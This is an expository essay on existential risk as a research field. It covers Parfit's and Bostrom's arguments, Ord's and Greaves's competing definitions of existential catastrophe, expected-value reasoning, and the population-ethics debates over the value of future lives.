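# Existential Risk as a Research Priority

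## What an existential risk is and how the argument for studying it runs

An existential risk is a risk that humanity will end or permanently lose most of the value its future could have held. Proposed examples include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and advanced artificial intelligence. A small research field has studied these risks since the early 2000s, and many of its members argue that the risks deserve far more study than they get. Their argument usually starts from a comparison in the last pages of *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984).

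Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. The difference between peace and the 99% war is ninety-nine times as large in deaths as the difference between the two wars. Parfit believed that most people would call the first difference greater, and that they were badly wrong, because if the last 1% die, future generations will never exist. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a single day, civilisation so far would fill a fraction of a second (about 0.4 seconds if it is 5,000 years old).

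Parfit expected two otherwise different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by total happiness, would point to the happiness that would never exist. People who care little about total happiness and much more about science, art and progress towards a just world would object to the loss of future achievements, since Parfit thought the highest ones lay in future centuries. People who think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody would not agree. In a later talk, Parfit tested their view by imagining that everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and have no children, so that nobody dies early but history ends. He thought this would be very bad, though he granted that the opposing principles are not obviously false.

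The comparison also assumes that the surviving 1%, some tens of millions of people, could rebuild. If they could not, humanity would already have lost most of its future in the 99% war, and the gap between that war and the 100% war, which mattered to Parfit, would shrink.

The standard definition came from another philosopher, Nick Bostrom (2002), who in *Existential Risks* sorted risks by how many people they threaten (one person, a local group or all of humanity) and how severe the harm would be. Harm is "endurable" if people can recover from it or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them permanently. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal, one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom (2013),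 in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, kept the definition but specified that the extinction must be premature and that the lost potential must be for *desirable* development, a word that introduces a value judgement.

"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term. Used broadly, it means a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover, but some writers, such as Todd (2017) in *The case for reducing existential risk*, use it only for disasters that leave recovery possible. Permanence distinguishes existential risks from other catastrophic risks. A world war fought with conventional weapons would not qualify as existential, nor would a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom said the same of a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan, but added that this does not make such events tolerable.

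### Where the idea came from

Nuclear weapons prompted most of the early thinking about existential risk. The Russell–Einstein Manifesto of 1955 warned that they might end the human race. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the journalist Jonathan Schell distinguished two losses that a nuclear war could bring: the deaths of everyone alive, and a "second death", the loss of all future generations. To show the difference, he imagined a war that kills billions but leaves a few million survivors, who may one day repopulate the Earth. He then imagined a substance that sterilises everyone but does no other harm, so that the species dies out without anyone's life being shortened.

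A year later the astronomer Carl Sagan estimated the size of the second loss. New calculations suggested that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken and chill the planet, so a war once expected to kill several hundred million people might kill everyone. Some commentators saw this as a tenfold difference, but Sagan (1983) also counted the people who would never be born. A successful species lasts roughly ten million years, or 100,000 lifetimes of 100 years. With about five billion people per lifetime, 500 trillion people are yet to come, which makes the stakes about a million times greater than in the smaller war. Parfit's comparison appeared in 1984. John Leslie's *The End of the World* followed in 1996, one of the few scholarly treatments of human extinction that Bostrom could later list. Bostrom's own 2002 paper widened the subject to include permanent losses short of extinction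 and technologies not yet built.

Schell and Sagan disagree about whether the stake in extinction is infinite, which matters a good deal for research. Schell held that it is, humanly speaking, infinite, and that any fraction of infinity is still infinity, so people must treat the mere possibility of extinction as if it were a certainty. This argument has force against gambling with nuclear arsenals, but it is useless for deciding what to study because it makes a one-in-ten risk equal to a one-in-a-billion risk. Sagan's stake is enormous but finite, so a risk's probability can still affect its priority.

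### Expected value and the comparison of problems

The standard way to weigh uncertain outcomes is by expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the results. Suppose a health ministry can fund one of two programmes. One will certainly save 1,000 lives. The other has a 1% chance of stopping an epidemic that would kill 500,000 people, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 0.01 × 500,000 + 0.99 × 0 = 5,000 lives, five times that of the safe programme, even though it will probably save nobody. Many people hesitate to choose the second programme on this basis. Existential risk makes the method even harder to accept, because at least 10¹⁶ lives are at stake on Bostrom's most conservative estimate, while the change in probability that anyone can bring about may be minute. Bostrom acknowledged that how to treat extremely small chances was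 an unresolved problem.

A large expected loss does not yet tell anyone where the next researcher or the next dollar should go. For that, people in this field use a test of scale, neglectedness and tractability (or "solvability"). The grant-maker Coefficient Giving first devised it, and a careers-advice charity developed it into the numerical version in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It splits the good that an extra dollar does into three factors:

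(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

These are scale, tractability and neglectedness, in that order, and the intermediate terms cancel. For example, suppose that completely solving a problem would be worth a million units of good, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling that sum would solve 1% of it. The extra $10 million buys 10,000 units, or one unit per $1,000. If the world already spent $1 billion and a doubling still solved 1%, each unit would cost $100,000. The hundredfold difference comes entirely from neglectedness. This assumes that returns diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling achieves about as much as the last. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the most likely pattern, though it allows for exceptions.

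All three inputs to the formula are uncertain for existential risk. Judging scale means comparing unlike goods. 80,000 Hours' scoring table gives a 1% reduction in the risk of extinction the same mark as eliminating extreme poverty, but the charity calls such trade-offs extremely uncertain, and someone who gives future people less weight would get a different ranking. Low spending is a good sign only when others have neglected a problem for bad reasons. Few institutes work on the causes of ageing, for instance, in part because many scientists believe the problem is very hard. Tractability is usually the hardest of the three to score. Decades of experience with HIV, malaria and tuberculosis indicate what more money for global health would achieve, but no comparable record exists for a catastrophe that has never happened. The test can also be gamed, because a problem defined narrowly around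 its most promising part will tend to score higher than one defined broadly.

### The argument in five premises

With these tools the case for studying existential risk can be laid out in steps, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

1. An existential catastrophe would be a vast loss. Support comes from ethical argument, together with estimates of how long the future could last and how many people it could hold. Observation can inform the estimates but cannot settle how much unborn people matter.
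2. The loss would be permanent. For extinction this is close to true by definition. For a collapse of civilisation it is an empirical claim, and the evidence is historical: how societies have fallen, and whether they or their neighbours rebuilt.
3. The probability is not negligible. Geology, astronomy and the long survival of the species bear on natural risks. For new technologies there are mostly expert surveys, forecasts and models.
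4. The world spends too little on the problem. Counts of papers, staff and money can show that it spends little. To show that this is *too* little takes an economic argument about what more spending would achieve.
5. More work, research included, would lower the probability. Here the evidence consists of cost-benefit studies, the history of particular risks that people have managed to reduce, and the record of the institutes that do the work.

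If all five hold, extra research on existential risk has a high expected value, and people trying to do the most good with the world's resources would pay for more of it.

The premises behave like factors in a product, so a very large value for one can make up for a small value for another. Bostrom relied on this in 2002 when he wrote that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but that even about 1% would merit very serious attention given how much is at stake. In 2013 he described estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical, conceded that they depend heavily on subjective judgement, and suggested that the strongest reason to regard the risk as significant might be the size of the stakes. Large stakes can make the risk significant in the sense of important, but they don't make a catastrophe more likely, so they give a reader who doubts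 premise 3 no new reason to believe it.

Large stakes support premise 5 less than they may seem to, because the work could do harm, and larger stakes magnify harm as much as benefit. Bostrom worried that new money would go to minor risks that suit established disciplines. Worse, he feared that governments could exploit speculative alarm to justify aggression or oppressive security bureaucracies, causing a net increase in existential risk. Someone who fully accepts the first four premises therefore still needs evidence that the research would reduce existential risk.

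Premise 1 has a modest version too. Todd made the popular case in a 2017 article, largely by saying that survival preserves the chance to solve every other problem. He later commented that the risks are too large and too neglected to ignore "whether or not you're into" longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. 80,000 Hours, the charity that published the article, has since said that even without any concern for future generations or animals, risks from AI and engineered pandemics would plausibly still top its ranking of world problems, provided that AI as capable as humans across the board arrives as soon as 2030. Without that forecast or its other distinctive assumptions, global health might come first. The argument can therefore survive without concern for the long-run future, but it then depends much more on premise 3, because a risk prioritized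 only for its threat to people now alive must be fairly likely and fairly soon.

### Why study has to come before experience

People have learned to handle most dangers by suffering from them. Epidemics, earthquakes and industrial accidents such as Bhopal and Chernobyl recur in some form, and each one leaves survivors who can change the rules. Bostrom pointed out in *Existential Risks* that this method fails for existential catastrophes, because either no one survives to apply the lesson or the survivors cannot undo the loss. Precautions therefore have to work the first time, and research has to replace the trial and error that it only supplements in most fields.

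The first atomic bomb is the clearest example. Before the Trinity test of 1945, some of the scientists involved feared that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Manhattan Project's scientific work, ordered a study of the question. Bostrom says this may have produced the first quantitative risk assessment of human extinction. Physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk at the time, because decisions should rest on the probability given the evidence then available. Setting off the bomb would also have answered the question, but if the fear had been correct, it could have caused human extinction.

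Relying on analysis in this way is risky because analyses contain mistakes. Suppose a calculation gives some disaster a one-in-a-billion chance, but one such calculation in a thousand has a fatal flaw, and the true chance in those cases averages one in ten thousand. The flawed cases then contribute 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, which is a hundred times the calculated risk. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate Bostrom's point that when the estimated risk is tiny, most of the remaining danger may come from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. An independent check of the reasoning can then be more useful than a more precise estimate.

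Nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe, but people can learn from smaller disasters. Disease monitoring, stockpiles of medicine and rehearsed quarantines improve with experience of ordinary epidemics, and Bostrom noted that the same measures would reduce the risk from the worst ones. Astronomers can find and track dangerous asteroids without waiting for one to hit. Researchers have the least evidence about technologies that have not been invented yet, and Bostrom expected most of the coming century's risk to come from these, in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method can assign a precise probability.

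## Telling permanent losses from catastrophes humanity can recover from

Whether a loss is permanent depends on what happens after the event that causes it. To account for this, Bostrom added two levels of scope that measure time to his grid of scope and severity in 2013. A risk's scope can be personal, local (a region or a distinct group), global (all or much of humanity), trans-generational (many generations) or pan-generational (all or almost all future generations). Its severity can be imperceptible (barely noticeable), endurable (serious but not completely ruinous to people's quality of life) or crushing (death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life). An existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. Bostrom classed a short-lived global tyranny as crushing but not pan-generational.

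A local famine is crushing for the people who starve. The Black Death was also crushing for its victims, and it killed 25–50% of Europeans, according to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. It fits best in the global row because it struck a large part of humanity, but it does not reach the pan-generational row. In 2002 Bostrom listed the plague among disasters that were terrible for those they hit but did not determine the long-term fate of the species.

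A nuclear war with survivors is also global and crushing, but its final place on the grid depends on later events that could take centuries. The war stays near the Black Death if the survivors or their descendants rebuild, but if they never do, it belongs beside extinction, which is always pan-generational and crushing. Two wars with the same death toll could therefore belong in different cells, and placing one on the grid soon after it happens requires predicting whether humanity will recover.

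### Kinds of existential catastrophe

Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes, according to whether humanity reaches "technological maturity" and what happens if it does. He defined technological maturity as having capabilities that bring economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Presumably, a mature civilisation could easily settle space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology and build artificial minds, though it need not do any of these things.

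Human extinction is an existential catastrophe if it happens before humanity reaches maturity. "Humanity" here means intelligent life that originated on Earth, so the evolution of *Homo sapiens* into a different species need not be a catastrophe. Extinction is also not an existential catastrophe if humanity realises much of its potential before dying out at the physical end of the universe. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never matures. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, level off somewhat above where it is now, or collapse and rebuild again and again. Endless cycles would need an unusual cause that destroys civilisation every time without ever killing everyone. Bostrom thought such a cycle was more likely to break over longer periods, with civilisation either advancing beyond it or collapsing for good.

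In a flawed realization, humanity matures but achieves only a small part of the value it could have, and cannot correct this. One of Bostrom's examples is a rich civilisation of machines that have no conscious experience. Humanity could also start well but with flaws that later cause decline, for instance if it splits into rival factions that can never reunite. In subsequent ruination, humanity matures with good prospects and later loses them, perhaps to hostile aliens. People today can do little to prevent such ruination except help humanity mature in good condition. They still need to estimate how likely it is, because it lowers the expected value of the future they are trying to protect.

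In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) instead classified existential catastrophes by the outcome that becomes permanent. The outcome can be a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a world where civilisation is intact but in a terrible form with little or no value (unrecoverable dystopia). Ord further divided dystopias by how many people want them, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some of the people in an "enforced" one want it, and most or all of the people in a "desired" one do. A world that permanently commits itself to a single fundamentalist religion could be a desired dystopia.

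Ord's and Bostrom's schemes agree about extinction and collapse without recovery, but they classify surviving civilisations differently. Ord counts a permanent world dictatorship as an unrecoverable dystopia, whatever its level of technology. Bostrom counts it as permanent stagnation if the regime blocks technical progress, and as flawed realization if the regime reaches technological maturity but wastes it. His 2002 paper makes the same distinction under different class names, listing a misguided world government that halts progress separately from a repressive one that does not.

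A pleasant society that never advances beyond today's technology is harder to classify. Bostrom calls it stagnation. Ord wrote that locking in the present state would be an existential catastrophe if humanity's potential greatly exceeds that state. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes his comparison with parents who decide not to educate their child. The child does not suffer immediately, but the parents may have ensured a catastrophic outcome later in life. Ord's threefold scheme has no obvious place for such a society, which is not terrible in any ordinary sense, and no separate class for repeated collapse.

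### Candidate definitions and the cases that test them

A list of types does not give a rule for deciding new cases. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves compared several possible rules by applying them to examples.

The simplest definition of an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species. This is too broad, because every species ends eventually, if only with the heat death of the universe. It would also count as a catastrophe if humans evolved into, or gave way to, other beings with the same morally important traits. Greaves therefore amended the definition to the *premature* extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. This version is clear but too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent collapse to subsistence living and a permanent world tyranny.

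*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) describes a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and prevents any rebellion through mass surveillance. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Most of the damage was done when the regime took over, because from then on something was bound to wipe out humanity eventually. If only extinction counts, however, the existential catastrophe was the eruption.

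Greaves's broader definitions count an event as an existential catastrophe if it is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. They assume that premature extinction would be enormously bad, which not every ethical theory accepts. One version, based on actual value, defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is whatever would be lost if everyone died immediately but painlessly.

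To test the actual-value definition, Greaves imagined helping someone to cross the road. The short delay changes which people are later conceived, and a century later one of them sets up a permanent world tyranny. Under this definition, helping that person was an existential catastrophe. Greaves found this "arguably a little strange" but not absurd, since nobody could have foreseen the result and nobody would have had reason to prevent it. Counting only the harm that is part of the event itself would avoid this conclusion, but it would also rule out the standard examples, because most of the loss from a tyranny or a collapse falls on later centuries. Counting only reasonably predictable harm would avoid it too, and this leads towards a definition based on expected value.

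Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed one: an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves's more exact version is an inequality:

E[V] − E_C[V] > α × (E[V] − E_X[V])

Here E[V] is the expected value of the future before the event C, E_C[V] is the expected value if C happens, and E_X[V] is the expected value if humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly. The fraction α sets how large the loss has to be. Greaves suggested that either 90% or 50% would be reasonable.

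The phrase "on the supposition that C happens" can be read in more than one way. Suppose that a dictatorship takes over the world and most people hope to overthrow it within their lifetimes. Only the rulers know that their technology makes this impossible. If everyone else then finds out, their expectations for the future collapse. The discovery only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened, but if the phrase means an ordinary update on new evidence, the discovery itself counts as a catastrophe. Greaves therefore used counterfactual imaging, which takes the probability of each possible world without the event and moves it to the worlds that would have resulted if the event had happened. On this method, the discovery leaves the expected value of the future roughly unchanged, because learning that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent.

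The definition also has to specify which probabilities it uses. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective chances in mind. Greaves leaned towards the probabilities that the available evidence supports, because the objective chance of a political event may depend on the level at which it is described, such as psychology or social science. But evidence-based probabilities raise a problem for events that are already known. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent tyranny began that year, then supposing in 2023 that it began doesn't change anyone's expectations, so the tyranny seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. One answer is to judge an event by the evidence available just before it happened.

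Most writers, including Bostrom and Ord, define existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's "potential". Greaves considered three readings of that word. If potential is the value of the best future that is still possible, then a dictatorship with a 1% chance of overthrow does not reduce it, which is clearly the wrong answer. Even extinction might not reduce it, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle bring humanity back. If potential is what humanity could expect by following the best possible policy, then the definition wrongly excludes many scenarios that people worry about because they expect humanity to act badly. The third reading treats potential as expected value, which makes this definition equivalent to the one based on expected value.

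Greaves restored permanence as an explicit condition because of an example in which a sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, tortures them all, and dies leaving the rest of the future unharmed. The loss of expected value could be as large as in extinction, but the harm is over by 2200. Greaves therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that brings about the *permanent* loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Nobody expects anything like the sadist example to happen, and the risks that do worry people would reduce the value of the whole future.

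### A dictatorship that will probably last for ever

A numerical example shows how much depends on the choice of definition. Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world and has a 90% chance of lasting for ever. Let the expected value of humanity's future be 100 units before the takeover, and let immediate extinction have a value of 0. If the regime never ends, the future is worth 5. If it falls, humanity regains its old prospects, worth 100, since even two centuries of misery would be a tiny part of a very long future.

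On the day of the takeover, the expected value of the future drops to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, a loss of 85.5%. The definitions then give different answers:

| Definition | If the regime lasts for ever | If it falls after 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Premature extinction | Not an existential catastrophe, because humanity survives | Not an existential catastrophe |
| Loss of actual value | An existential catastrophe, though nobody could be sure of it on the first day | Not an existential catastrophe |
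| Loss of expected value, with α at 50% | An existential catastrophe from the first day | An existential catastrophe, later reversed |
| Loss of the best possible future | An existential catastrophe only once escape is impossible | Not an existential catastrophe |

Bostrom's wording, which requires "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential, does not settle whether a takeover by a regime that humanity has only a slight chance of escaping is an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discussed such a case and found both answers odd. It seems wrong to say no, because the takeover is exactly the sort of event people want to prevent. But saying yes is odd too, because if humanity does escape, the loss was not permanent.

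They solved this by counting changes in expected value as they happen. Suppose that after fifty years the regime crushes the last resistance and the chance of escape falls to zero. The expected value drops from 14.5 to 5, a loss of about two-thirds, which counts as a second existential catastrophe. If the regime falls instead, the expected value rises from 14.5 back to 100. Cotton-Barratt and Ord called such an event an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale.

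The expected-value definition lets us classify the takeover on the first day, but the answer depends on an arbitrary threshold, α. If α is 90%, a loss of 85.5% is too small and the takeover does not qualify. If the regime is so cruel that its permanent rule would be worth −20, worse than extinction, the expected value falls to −8 and the takeover qualifies at either threshold. Greaves's condition of permanence should also depend on what people can expect on the first day, namely that every later period will go worse than it otherwise would have. If it required that the regime never in fact end, we would again have to wait to find out whether the takeover qualifies.

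The choice of definition makes little difference to someone deciding whether to prevent the takeover. Greaves pointed out that even if only actual losses count, preventing an event that would probably cause one still reduces existential risk. The choice matters more when people report probabilities, because two forecasters could agree on every fact and still give different totals. Suppose that the chance of such a takeover this century is 2%. A forecaster who counts only actual losses will add 1.8 percentage points to the total existential risk, while one who counts expected losses with α at 50% will add the full 2. If the regime had only a 45% chance of lasting forever, the expected loss would fall to about 43%, below the threshold, so the second forecaster would add nothing, while the first would still add 0.9 points.

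Loose wording causes similar confusion. Convergence Analysis cites a paper that gave a pandemic from a certain kind of research a one-in-ten-thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". The phrase presumably meant "causing an existential catastrophe", since almost any global pandemic carries some risk of one.

### Judging permanence in advance

Nobody can observe that a loss is permanent at the moment it happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) emphasises that waiting does not fully solve this problem. A civilisation that has not recovered by a certain date may still recover later, and a low estimated chance of recovery does not make a collapse irreversible. Anyone who calls a loss permanent has to show why recovery would remain impossible. Greaves's secret dictatorship example shows that people can also make the opposite mistake, reasonably hoping for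 recovery when it is already impossible.

Claims that a loss would be permanent therefore rest largely on arguments about what would prevent recovery. In 2013, Bostrom started from the assumption that survivors of a collapse of civilisation would eventually rebuild, so anyone who predicts otherwise has to explain what would stop them. He had suggested in 2002 that a society starting again might have too little coal, oil and minerals, because modern societies have used up much of what is easiest to extract. However, survivors who inherited good technical records would have an advantage that their ancestors lacked. Historical cases of rebuilding are also relevant. A dictatorship might make itself permanent by combining constant surveillance with drugs or other techniques that control people's minds.

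Slow catastrophes also raise the problem of when to date the loss. Ord dated it to the point of no return, so a climate disaster that ends civilisation in 2300 counts as a catastrophe of this century if people make it unavoidable now. This is the right date for anyone who wants to prevent the disaster, but people may be unable to identify it at the time.

A disaster from which humanity can recover may also make an unrecoverable one more likely. Sienicki and Sienicki set out the arithmetic for catastrophes involving AI, but it applies to any kind. The total probability of an existential catastrophe has two parts:

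P(existential) = P(disaster) × (1 − Q) + P(existential, without the disaster)

where Q is the probability that humanity avoids every permanent loss even though the disaster happens. Suppose that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 10% and that Q is 95%. Suppose also that a century without the war has a 1% chance of some other existential catastrophe. The total is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 1% = 1.4%. Preventing the war altogether would bring it down to 1%. If food reserves and preserved technical knowledge raised Q to 98%, the total would be 1.1%, most of the same benefit without stopping the war. These figures are invented, but they show why someone concerned only with permanent losses might still study a war that humanity would probably survive.

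Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) give a reason to expect such links. They distinguish a hazard from people's vulnerability and exposure to it, and suggest that when a complex system like civilisation collapses, vulnerability and exposure may contribute more to existential risk than the hazard does. A drought or epidemic that today's world could manage might kill all of a few million survivors who had no food reserves or working government.

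A disaster could also make an existential catastrophe less likely. Bostrom thought that a major disaster short of an existential one might finally persuade people to take prevention seriously, though he called this the worst possible way to focus minds. The formula suggests checking how much any given disaster would raise the probability of an existential catastrophe. A disaster that would barely change this probability may deserve study because of the people it would kill, but it adds little to the case for studying existential risk.

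### Values inside the definitions

Many people would object to the terms "potential" and "technological maturity" because they depend on a view about which futures are worth having. A peaceful farming society of a billion people might give up new technology, treat everyone well and last for a billion years, until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. In Bostrom's scheme this is permanent stagnation, which he considered comparable in seriousness to extinction because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. By his figures, the farmers' world would contain about 10¹⁶ lives, while one estimate for a future of mainly computer-based minds is 10⁵². Someone who sees no loss in lives that never begin, or who doubts that software can have a life at all, has little reason to call the farmers' world a catastrophe.

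Bostrom also wrote that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe, although many people would be relieved if humanity did so.

Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. He described extinction and permanent stagnation as purely descriptive classes, but said that flawed realization and subsequent ruination require a value judgement. He compared the concept to "democracy". Anyone can see that a jar of pebbles is not a democracy, whatever their politics, but some borderline cases cannot be settled without taking a normative position. Similarly, almost anyone would agree that something had gone terribly wrong if a small population lived in misery in a wrecked ecosystem, surrounded by powerful technology that nobody used. Where people are unsure whether an outcome would be bad, Bostrom proposed treating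 it as a risk for that reason, much as they would treat a cave as dangerous if they could not tell whether a lion was inside.

This reply works better for flawed realization than for the farmers. Whether a society ever reaches technological maturity is a factual question, and answering it does not settle the evaluative question of whether stagnation is a disaster. Bostrom partly conceded this when he wrote that it is not a conceptual truth that existential catastrophes are bad. One might, for example, prevent a worse one. But if calling an event an existential catastrophe does not imply that it is bad, showing that the label fits does not by itself give us a reason to prevent the event.

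Greaves doubted that a purely descriptive definition would help much. Under an evaluative definition, people with different values agree that existential catastrophes are terrible but disagree about which events count. A descriptive definition would settle which events count and leave them disagreeing about how bad those events are. Some critics within the field would rather study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which kinds of society are worth having. This is largely possible for extinction and collapse, because researchers can ask whether anyone would survive a nuclear winter, or whether survivors could smelt iron again, without agreeing on what would make the future valuable. They cannot set that question aside for a desired dystopia, where most or all of the inhabitants are content and only a value judgement could show that anything has gone wrong.

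## Ethical arguments about what is lost with the future

The case for studying existential risk begins with the premise that an existential catastrophe would be a vast loss. Proponents usually defend this premise by counting the future lives that would be lost. In 2013, Bostrom made a deliberately cautious estimate, assuming that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. That gives 10⁹ × 10⁹ = 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Lowering the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, as much as saving 100 million people for certain.

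The sum leaves out space settlement and computer-based minds, which would make it far larger. It also counts the whole billion years as the benefit of preventing one catastrophe, although a later one might cut them short. Its moral assumptions are that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, that a life counts equally no matter when someone lives it, that future lives are good on balance, and that creating a good life makes the world better. The table gives the value of the same tiny reduction in risk when one assumption changes. Only the first row is Bostrom's; the others use invented figures or today's population.

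| Assumption changed | Expected value of the reduction |
|---|---|
| None | 100 million lives |
| Total value can never exceed that of a trillion lives | 10,000 lives |
| Lives lose 1% of their weight for each year they lie in the future | 10 lives |
| The future has a 60% chance of being good and a 40% chance of being equally bad | 20 million lives |
| Only people now alive count | About 80 lives |

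The argument still works with a much weaker first assumption. If just 1% of what makes the future valuable adds up without limit, the reduction is still worth a million lives. But adding up welfare leads to a well-known problem, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total of 10¹². Two trillion people with a welfare of 1, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of 2 × 10¹² and so would be a better population. One way to avoid this is to subtract a "critical level" *c* from each person's welfare *u* before adding, so that the value of a population is the sum of (*u* − *c*). With *c* at 10, the two trillion lives count as a huge loss, and so would a long human future in which most people had a welfare of 5, even though each of them was glad to be alive.

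Giving less weight to later lives would greatly reduce the estimated loss. At a discount rate of 1% a year, ten million new lives a year for a billion years weigh only as much as a billion lives today. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount rate would defeat their argument that effects on the far future matter most. They use a rate of zero, as almost all moral philosophers and many economists do. One reason is that, at 1% a year, one death today would matter more than 20,000 deaths a thousand years from now. People may still have stronger duties to their own children than to distant descendants. That would limit how much they must sacrifice for the far future, but it would not make the loss of that future any smaller.

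### Delay and safety

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many possible lives go unlived while humanity stays on one planet. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, each second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean the loss of more than 10¹³ possible lives. With computer-based minds, the figure would be about 10²⁹. This seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible.

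Bostrom concluded that utilitarians should prioritise safety over speed, because a delay removes only a small part of a very long future, while an existential catastrophe removes all of it. If the future would last a billion years, a year's delay loses about a billionth of its value, so an extra percentage point of existential risk is as bad as ten million years of delay. Bostrom put the figure at more than ten million because galaxies last for billions of years. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point. This advice matches maxipok, Bostrom's rule of thumb that people should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. According to the EA Forum entry *Astronomical waste*, many writers now use that phrase, from the title of Bostrom's paper, for the loss from never expanding into space at all.

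Bostrom's advice changes if only existing people count. Sudden extinction in 2003 would have taken about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss he considered similar in scale to the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would then be very important but not overriding. He added that some people then alive might survive to enjoy vastly longer and better lives, and thought it overconfident to put the chance below about 1%. This possibility makes speed matter again, because people die of old age while they wait. A utilitarian who counts only existing people might therefore accept some extra risk of extinction for faster progress, but a total utilitarian would not.

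### Whether creating people counts

On person-affecting views, the last assumption in Bostrom's sum is false, because if nobody is born, there is nobody for whom this is worse. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reached a similar result from contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. She considered four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two, which concern harm to existing people, so the loss of future generations would not make extinction more wrong.

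Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, replied with an idea from Parfit's late work that existence can be *good for* a person without being *better for* them than never existing, much as a life can go well without being compared to another. Future people might then have a claim to exist, though not one equal to an existing person's claim to help. This removes the logical objection that creating someone cannot benefit them, but it does not settle how much the claim weighs. Even a very weak claim could outweigh everything else if multiplied by 10¹⁶, but contractualists generally refuse to multiply claims this way.

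Another reply attacks the thought behind person-affecting views, that adding a happy person is morally neutral. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, sets out the problem, which the philosopher John Broome discovered, with small numerical examples. The numbers below are welfare levels:

| Outcome | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
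| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 |

Neutrality must mean that adding Ben makes the outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If it meant "equally good", B and E would each be as good as A, and so as good as each other, but E is better for Ben and no worse for Ann. C is better than B, because it has more total welfare and shares it equally, and B is not worse than A. So C cannot be worse than A, even though Ann has lost a unit and the only other change, adding Ben, was supposed to be neutral. Adding Ben has therefore cancelled her loss. It can also cancel a gain: E is better than D but not better than A, so D cannot be better than A, even though Ann has gained a unit.

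Broome rejected neutrality, the view that adding people to the world makes it neither better nor worse, because it implies that adding people can cancel out other good or bad effects. Others accept this implication and keep neutrality. On their view, the misery of some future people would no longer show that extinction is better, but the achievements of future people might not show that it is worse either.

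The philosopher Johann Frick holds that we have reason to make people happy only if they exist, because people matter as individuals and not as containers for happiness. The forum essay *Against Conditional Beneficence* answers that one can refuse to treat people as interchangeable and still have reason to create them. That seems logically right, but it will not persuade someone who simply doesn't feel that we have reason to create happy strangers.

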